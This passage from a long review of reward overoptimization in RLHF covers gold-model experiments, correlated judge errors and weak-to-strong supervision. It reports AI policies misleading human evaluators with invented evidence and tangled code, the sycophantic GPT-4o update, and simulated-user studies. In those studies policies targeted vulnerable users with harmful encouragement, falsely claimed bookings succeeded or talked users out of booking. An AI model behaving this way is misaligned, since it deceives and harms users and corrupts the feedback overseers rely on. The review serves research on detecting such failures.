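The researchers assessed these responses themselves, without human raters. Few people, however, would probably prefer an invented excuse to the essay they had asked for, and the example shows that exploits learned against a proxy can also work on a gold judge that the policy never trained against. High agreement between the proxy and gold judges did not predict when this would happen. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used criteria written by the gold judge reached 0.90, yet the gold scores of policies trained against it still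 fell. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached only 0.86, but policies trained against it fooled the gold judge, presumably because the reasoning judge had learned some of the gold judge's mistakes along with its reasoning.

Researchers sometimes use the gold model for more than grading. Ono and colleagues, for example, also used theirs to choose training settings. Choosing the run with the highest gold score is a weak form of best-of-n sampling over policies instead of responses. It favours any policy that happens to exploit one of the gold model's weaknesses, even if no run was optimized against the gold model.

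## When the judges who are misled are people

People easily rejected the gibberish and repeated prompts that some reward models overrated. A wrong answer with a plausible argument is harder to reject. The argument raises h, the value the evaluator assigns, without changing the answer's worth, w. If optimization makes a policy more persuasive in this way, its evaluators become less accurate as training continues.

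Measuring this effect requires human evaluators, an optimized policy and tasks with known correct answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used all three in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

### Known answers and little time

The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long passages. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct option and the most popular wrong one. The policy chose an option and argued for it. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

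Wen and colleagues used PPO to optimize policies with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they compared two proxy reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments, and the general one on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. Because there were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, the researchers studied how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

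The researchers hired 45 people to judge the answers and 20 to judge the programs, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. That left 35 native English speakers for the answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and ten students with Python experience for the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage, but its roughly 5,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the initial or the optimized policy.

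### More approval without more correct answers

Evaluators judged both policies' outputs on 250 questions or problems in each setup.

| Task and proxy reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
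| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any setup, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The last column gives the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and 18.3 points for programs. The rate covers only items that both policies got wrong, so it compares errors on the same items. Each rate is based on roughly 100 outputs and has a standard error of about five points, too small to explain increases of this size.

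Even before optimization, the evaluators judged the answers poorly, given that guessing between two options would be wrong 50% of the time. After optimization with the task-specific reward model, they did worse than guessing. Random mistakes alone would not cause that, so some of the errors were probably systematic.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes for answers from both policies. They spent slightly longer on the optimized policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

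As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness and had people judge 160 of the items. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than they had with the proxy rewards. Most of the effect therefore depended on what the training rewarded, not on reinforcement learning alone.

### How the policies misled people

Both question-answering policies invented evidence, but the optimized policy's evidence was more convincing. In one answer about academic publishing, it made up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also picked misleading passages from the text and argued consistently for one option. The initial policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice.

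The optimized programs tended to pass the evaluators' own tests, which the policy had never seen. In one case, the optimized program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The initial policy's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test, so the evaluator rejected the better program. The optimized programs were also more tangled and had fewer helper functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests.

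### Misleading a person and exploiting a reward

Wen and colleagues argued that misleading people is both harder and more harmful than exploiting a training reward. It is more harmful because people don't reject the bad output. They can see that an unreadable summary is bad and refuse to use it, even if it scores well on an automatic measure, but a wrong program that its reviewer has approved goes into use.

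Misleading the final evaluators is harder than exploiting the proxy reward because the policy receives the proxy reward throughout training but never sees the evaluators' verdicts. It has to learn behavior that misleads them and also earns a high proxy reward. Many proxy rewards are also simpler than a person's judgment, so a crude trick can score well on them.

The argument about harm is the stronger of the two. How hard it is to mislead people depends on how closely the proxy resembles them, and in the programming task the researchers modelled the proxy on their evaluators' habits. The proxy's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts. The proxy therefore predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person could. This left little proxy error, but it also meant that training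 on the proxy rewarded the policy for exploiting the evaluators' weaknesses.

### What a gold model would have recorded

Wen and colleagues measured correctness and approval separately, which a gold-model experiment cannot do. If correctness and approval are each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average evaluator error is the approval rate minus the correctness rate. With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, so the average error grew by 11.2 points.

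| Quantity | Change under the general reward model | Counterpart in a gold-model experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score, r | Rose | Proxy score |
| Human approval, h | +9.4 points | Gold score |
| Correctness, w | −1.8 points | None |
| Average evaluator error, h − w | +11.2 points | Zero by definition |

A gold model that imitated these evaluators well would have recorded the rise in approval as an improvement, with no sign of overoptimization.

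A gold model could also have been a better judge than the evaluators, since a large model can read the whole passage in seconds and check whether a quotation appears in it. Its score might then have stayed flat or fallen, which would have reflected the quality of the answers more accurately. But the researchers could not have learned from that score how the people behaved, because the hurried evaluators approved answers that the gold model would have rejected.

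### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage needed to check the answer. During training, the policy received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A policy without enough information to answer can still earn more reward by producing better arguments.

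When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the proxy reward again rose and accuracy again fell somewhat. The optimized policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They attributed the original failure entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs casts doubt on that. In that run, they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the proxy reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. A policy with chance accuracy could still have become more persuasive, and only human ratings would have shown whether it had.

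Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators cannot check a long text in a short time either. That is a fair description of many evaluators, but the original paper presented the setup as standard RLHF and did not mention that the reward models lacked the passage. A developer would not normally train a policy on questions it had no means of answering.

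The programming result is less affected. The training setup truncated about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment, test the task-specific reward model or repeat any of the human evaluations.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and it makes the size of the effect a poor guide to other training runs. But it does not overturn the finding that people who had the passage in front of them approved far more wrong answers after optimization than before, whatever led the policy to write them.

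A separate study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that RLHF raised both satisfaction and misleading language. More than 80% of responses received the top rating after training, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark of political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is a less controlled example. The update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

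OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this signal, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and so had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

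OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on tests by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but did not explicitly identify sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

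The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In its user trials, it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users' ratings were therefore used both in training the model and in deciding to release it, much as the same labellers provided the training data and judged the copied summaries in 2019. The expert testers' unease did not depend on these ratings, but it was a vague impression and hard to weigh against favourable statistics.

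OpenAI did not establish how much the thumbs data contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run that removed only the new signal. It also did not publish figures for the users' ratings. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem was evaluator error (users approving of flattery) and how much was proxy error (training exaggerating a mild preference). The favourable trial suggests that evaluator error played some part. It is unknown whether users would have rated the model lower after longer use. OpenAI monitored feedback after the release and soon found the behaviour unacceptable, but did not say whether the ratings had fallen.

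Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's average score and how often users reacted with a heart. Yet the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely reward a refusal. A proxy can predict users' reactions very well and still do little to reward truthfulness.

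### Simulated users with a built-in weakness

In both cases, the researchers could not control how easily the evaluators could be misled. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had this control in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* because they used language models to play users with known weaknesses. Micah Carroll co-led this work and later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

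The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already received safety training. It talked with simulated users in four settings, and another language model rated each conversation on the user's behalf. The researchers repeatedly trained the policy on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

| Setting | Weakness of the simulated user | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Rewards support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
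| Booking a ticket | Cannot see that the booking failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Has a good experience after doing it, then gives higher ratings | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Rewards agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The policy trained directly on the users' ratings, without a reward model to predict them. It therefore had no separate proxy whose errors it could exploit, and the harm came from evaluator error, which gold-model experiments leave out. Earlier experiments on control tasks had used simulated teachers with chosen faults for a similar purpose, but those faults did not include being deceived by what the policy said.

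Williams and colleagues had built the weakness themselves, so they could also vary how many users had it. In the therapy setting, they made some users easy to manipulate and had the rest give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else appropriately. This strategy earns the most reward because the other 98% would mark down harmful advice.

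Averages and spot checks can easily miss such behaviour. If a policy misbehaves only with 2% of users, a random sample of 30 conversations has a 55% chance of including none of those users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the policy trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original model. Most gold-model experiments use a single judge with one set of preferences, so they contain no vulnerable minority for a policy to target.

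Adding a second judge helped only partly. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it flagged as harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. The judge detected open encouragement of drug use much more reliably than this subtler manipulation. Adding ordinary safety data to the training mix improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the mix.

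### What remains assumed about real users

These experiments show what a policy can learn if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do so or in which situations. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated ratings do not represent real feedback in every setting, and called the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. They argued that the results still matter if even a small minority of users behaves this way. They did not use real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such a policy would be expensive and ethically difficult, and they cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support. That study offers weaker support now that Carroll and others have shown how unusual its question-answering setup was.

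Paid annotators may also be harder to manipulate than users. Williams and colleagues noted that a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves during a conversation, which a policy could use to manipulate them individually. Since gold models usually imitate annotators, even a perfect imitation would not capture manipulation tailored to individual users.

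Deliberately built failures can also differ from those that arise in other ways. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A version of this detector had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the programs that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real users. The researchers used automatic classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They wanted to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as when Claude confirmed a persecution story or wrote someone's messages to a partner. Users gave conversations with each of the three kinds of distortion a thumbs-up more often than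 average.

Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or judgments in ways that did not reflect their own values, often because the users said they regretted it. People can apparently correct a favorable judgment once they see the consequences, but someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to. The study does not show that the ratings were mistaken in every case. The ratings cover whole conversations, come only from users who chose to give them, and cannot be used to tell how the same people would have rated a different response.

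Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a serious personal crisis, in about one in 300 ordinary conversations. This is a lower rate than in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, where the smallest vulnerable group reported was 2% of users. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because a person in crisis does not necessarily reward harmful advice. In the simulation, the targeting showed little sign of weakening as the group shrank.

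Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model shared the users' apparent preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite problematic responses and used best-of-n sampling, with up to 32 responses per prompt, against a standard Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not change the rate of problematic responses much, so the reward model was close to neutral, whereas users had tended to rate such conversations more highly. If researchers used this reward model as the gold judge, its scores would do little to reveal a policy that had learned to win users' approval this way.

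## Generative judges in 2026 and errors that models share

A gold model can expose a proxy's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Researchers who deliberately searched for weaknesses in reward models had mostly found ones specific to a single model, but Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that reward models are substantially correlated. By 2026, some researchers were using generative judges, which write out a verdict, as both proxy and gold, and the two sometimes came from the same family of pretrained models.

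### From Reddit votes to a policy

Raychev and colleagues studied short-story writing, a task without correct answers. Their data came from LitBench, which pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. After filtering for vote margin, posting time and length, the story with more votes counts as the better one, and no annotator compared the two side by side.

The researchers trained the gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 21,000 of these pairs to pick the better story. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The gold judge then relabelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy judges, which were smaller Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies were also Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the proxy picked one. Online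 direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the policy to make the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

Human opinion enters this process only at the start, and some of it is lost at each step. One 4-billion-parameter proxy matched the gold judge's labels on 83% of pairs, and the gold judge matched the human votes on 79%. If these disagreements were independent of each other, the proxy would match the votes on only about 69% of pairs (0.79 × 0.83 + 0.21 × 0.17).

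### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

The study used two kinds of proxies. Answer-only judges named the better story immediately and were trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. On fixed pairs of human-written stories, thinking judges were more accurate at every size.

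When the judges trained policies, this order usually reversed. The gold judge compared stories from every tenth training step, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. The table shows the Elo lead of the best policy trained by an answer-only judge over the best one trained by a thinking judge.

| Policy parameters | Proxy parameters | Answer-only lead (Elo points) | 95% interval |
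|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The intervals reflect only the stored comparisons, and each curve comes from one training run, so repeating the training could change the results by more than the intervals suggest.

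Some policies trained with thinking judges clearly overoptimized. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and proxy, the proxy's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. With that drop, the gold judge would prefer the later policy's story to the earlier one's only about 15% of the time. Across the eight settings, policies trained with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. Larger policies also peaked earlier with a thinking judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end.

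Even among versions of the same judge, accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor guide to how good a policy the judge would train. A thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Fixed pairs of human-written stories contain few stories like those a policy writes late in training.

### What the gold judge may have favoured

The answer-only judges may have done better because they resemble the gold judge, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and was trained by the same method. Policies trained against them may have learned to write what such a model scores highly without making the stories better. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the thinking judges were trained by a different method.

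Raychev and colleagues checked the ranking with another judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared the stories that the gold judge had rated highest from each kind of training, on 40 prompts for each of two proxy sizes. It chose the answer-only story in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter proxies and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter proxies, or 42 of 80 overall. The gold ratings had put the answer-only stories ahead by 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%, or roughly 60 wins out of 80.

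The audit's 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, so the audit can't establish which kind of proxy was better, but it suggests that much of the lead depended on which model was the judge. The second judge is also a Qwen3 model, so human readers might disagree with both.

The top-rated stories were also repetitive. When the policy and proxy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. The gold judge could not penalize this because it compared only two stories for one prompt at a time. People comparing single pairs would have missed it too, but anyone who read ten stories in a row would have noticed.

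The researchers hypothesize that fine-tuning teaches a judge about the kind of text it has seen, in this case stories written by people, and that the judge may fall back on the preferences of its pretrained model as a policy's stories become less like those. If the gold judge and the answer-only proxies share these earlier preferences, part of the measured advantage reflects that similarity rather than what human readers like.

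To test this, they propose comparing the gold judge with the 32-billion-parameter model from before fine-tuning. Both would judge the same pairs of human stories, early policy stories and late policy stories, with controls for presentation order and invalid answers. If the hypothesis is right, the two models should agree more about late policy stories than about human ones. Nobody has yet reported results from such a test. The researchers add that agreement alone would not show that the stories had become worse for people.

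Other evidence shows that a judge can keep biases from the pretrained model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. They then had the reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward models favoured words about freedom and achievement, while the Gemma ones favoured words about love and relationships.

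In training on 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between reward models built from Qwen and those built from the other two. The gold judge for stories learned from only 21,000 pairs. But one-word answers are very different from stories, and Christian and colleagues did not study a gold model and its proxy. Their results make the hypothesis more plausible but do not test it.

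Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Reasoning proxies led to higher gold scores, but they did so through responses that misled the gold judge. The gold judge also reasoned before scoring, and it came from a different model family than the proxies. Proxies trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's written reasoning, led to ordinary overoptimization. Yet on fixed responses, the 4-billion-parameter version of these proxies agreed with the gold judge almost as closely as the version trained on that reasoning.

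In both studies, the proxies that worked most like the gold judge were the most successful. We would expect this if gold scores partly reward resemblance to the gold judge, but the studies differ in task, models and training algorithm, so other explanations remain possible.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement of shared error. It covers 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

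The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

Shared errors inflate grades because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same family. In a gold-model experiment, the policy is usually weaker than the gold judge.

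Newer models also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on three natural language inference datasets. One hundred people had labelled each item, and a judge erred if it disagreed with the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the dataset. On the main dataset, differences in item difficulty alone would have produced a correlation of only about 0.06. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing companies. Using a gold judge from another company therefore does not ensure independent errors.

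Kohli estimated that the nine models provided as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten people. By the same formula, the human figures correspond to error correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. But the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and uses the human majority as the answer key, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. The comparison therefore leaves out much of the systematic human error that would matter in RLHF.

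Whether models share errors seems to depend more on their size than on who made them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. That low correlation does not necessarily extend to the usual gold-model design, in which a small proxy learns from a large gold model's labels, including the wrong ones.

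Judges with different designs can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language-model judges on about 5,000 items that people had also judged. Jev returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

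| Study | Models compared | Standard of correctness | Measure | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models | Answer key | Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kohli | Nine judges | Majority of 100 people | Average error correlation | 0.33–0.39 | 0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading judges | Benchmark labels | Average error correlation | 0.56 | 0 |
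| Hossain and colleagues | Leading and small open judges | Benchmark labels | Average error correlation | 0.07 | 0 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Jev and three language models | Human ratings | Repetition of Jev's most confident errors | 96% | 50% |

Noise in the human labels can inflate such figures, because it looks like an error that all the judges share. Suppose two judges have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, and the human rating used to measure them has noise with a variance of 1. The noise enters both measured errors and gives them a correlation of 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that using two separate references removes the problem, provided that the references' errors are independent.

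This matters most for the results on Jev. Of its 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. A majority vote of 100 people is much less noisy, so noise is a weaker explanation for Kohli's correlations.

### How a shared error hides overoptimization

Let w be the worth of a response and c the error that the gold model and proxy share. Let a be the gold model's additional error and b the proxy's. The gold score g and the proxy score r are then

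g = w + c + a

r = w + c + b

Assume that a and b are uncorrelated with each other and with w and c. Two lines of algebra give

Cov(r, w) = Var(w) + Cov(w, c)

Cov(r, g) = Var(w + c)

If the scores are jointly normal, dividing these covariances by Var(r) gives the average change in worth and in gold score per unit increase in proxy score. Because a variance cannot be negative, the gold score cannot fall as the proxy score rises. Worth falls if Cov(w, c) is below −Var(w), meaning that the shared error strongly favours worse responses.

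| Quantity | Shared error unrelated to worth | Shared error favours worse responses |
|---|---|---|
| Var(w) | 1 | 1 |
| Var(c) | 1 | 4 |
| Cov(w, c) | 0 | −1.5 |
| Var(b) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change in gold score per unit of proxy score | +0.67 | +0.80 |
| Change in worth per unit of proxy score | +0.33 | −0.20 |

If the error that the models share is unrelated to response quality, the improvement measured by the gold score doubles. If the shared error favours worse responses, optimization makes the responses worse while the gold score rises faster than before.

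The last column describes a gold model that tends to rank responses in the wrong order. This is unlikely for ordinary responses, on which good reward models usually agree with people, but more plausible for responses from a heavily optimized policy. In the 2020 summarization experiment, the reward model eventually gave higher scores to policies that people liked less.

The gold score fell in 2022, which can happen only if the calculation's assumptions fail. They fail, for example, if the proxy's own error b is largest on responses with low gold scores. Better training reduces b, but it also teaches the proxy more of the gold model's peculiarities, which turns part of a into c. The correlations measured between separately trained models could therefore understate the overlap between a gold model and a proxy trained on its labels.

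### A weak model in the role of the fallible human

Gold-model experiments usually use a labeller more capable than the learner. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reversed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study in which small models labelled data for much larger ones. The small models represented people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers had separate correct labels, so they could measure the labeller's errors, which are zero by definition in a gold-model experiment.

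They reported how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the weak labeller) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak labeller)

If the labeller is right 60% of the time, and the larger model reaches 75% when trained on the labeller's answers and 80% when trained on correct ones, the larger model has recovered three quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%. The larger model usually did better than its labeller. On standard language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family came close to GPT-3.5's level when trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level, provided that the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. Larger learners also copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller ones.

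Results were much worse on the task most relevant to RLHF, which was predicting people's preferences between chatbot responses. With ordinary training, the larger models recovered only about 10% of the gap. The task used people's preferences as the correct labels, so any mistakes they made counted as correct. The study measured the reward models' accuracy on comparisons but did not optimize policies against them.

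Burns and colleagues listed two ways the analogy with human supervisors fails. Future models pretrained on human text may imitate human errors much more easily than today's models imitate a small model's errors. Pretraining also gives current models many examples of people doing these tasks well, so weak labels may only need to bring out what the models have already learned. Abilities beyond the human level might be harder to bring out. A third difference is that a small model's mistakes come largely from limited ability, whereas the labellers who rewarded copied summaries could read well but used a shortcut.

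### Gold models as auditors of human labels

Some researchers have used gold models to check human judgments. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) assembled a committee of eight highly ranked reward models. They applied it to a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. For each pair, they counted how many models agreed with the human choice.

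| Models agreeing with the human label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

For over 25% of the labels, fewer than half of the models agreed with the label, which the researchers took as a sign that the human feedback was highly unreliable. This assumes that the models are the better judges. To examine the disagreements, three annotators relabelled 160 pairs and could also mark both responses as good or both as bad. The more models had agreed with an original label, the more often the new annotators agreed with it too, so the committee's votes were informative about label quality.

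Some human labels were plainly wrong. For a question about what to buy a dog for Christmas, the response labelled as better suggested asking the dog, while the other suggested a bed, a pillow or toys. Among the labels that all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected, 64% were clear mistakes like this. Even if 64% of all the labels that the eight models unanimously rejected were clear mistakes, they would make up only about 4.5% of the dataset.

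Many other disagreements had no clear source of error. Some questions were matters of taste, and some annotators had different standards for helpfulness or harm. In the harmlessness data, the new annotators often called both responses bad, which the reward models could not do.

Unanimity among models is also weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on the main dataset, the human majority still disagreed with them 9.1% of the time. Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset automatically. With GPT-4 as the judge, a policy trained on the cleaned version won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original, but this doesn't show that people would prefer the new policy.

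People and models may also disagree because they apply different rules. In one set of learner essays studied by Rao and Callison-Burch, 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two levels, but no language-model judge put more than 4.2% there. They suspected that the raters had followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the models' low scores would be reasonable given the incomplete instructions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because another model that returns only probabilities, Perplexity's Decider, received the same criteria and matched the labels about as often as the raters matched one another.

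In mathematics, researchers can check a gold model against correct answers instead of human preferences. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used 14 reward models to choose among up to 1,024 answers to each problem. They measured overoptimization once with a gold reward model and once by whether the answers were correct, and tested how well 16 benchmark designs predicted each measure. For one policy, the best design explained 88% of the variation between reward models in the gold-based measure and 94% in the correctness-based measure. For another policy, the figure was 84% for both measures.

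The gold model was therefore a good substitute for correctness in this comparison, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had selected it because it was the best at choosing correct answers, and the other reward models had not been trained on its labels. Researchers have no comparable answer key for selecting a gold judge of stories, essays or conversation.
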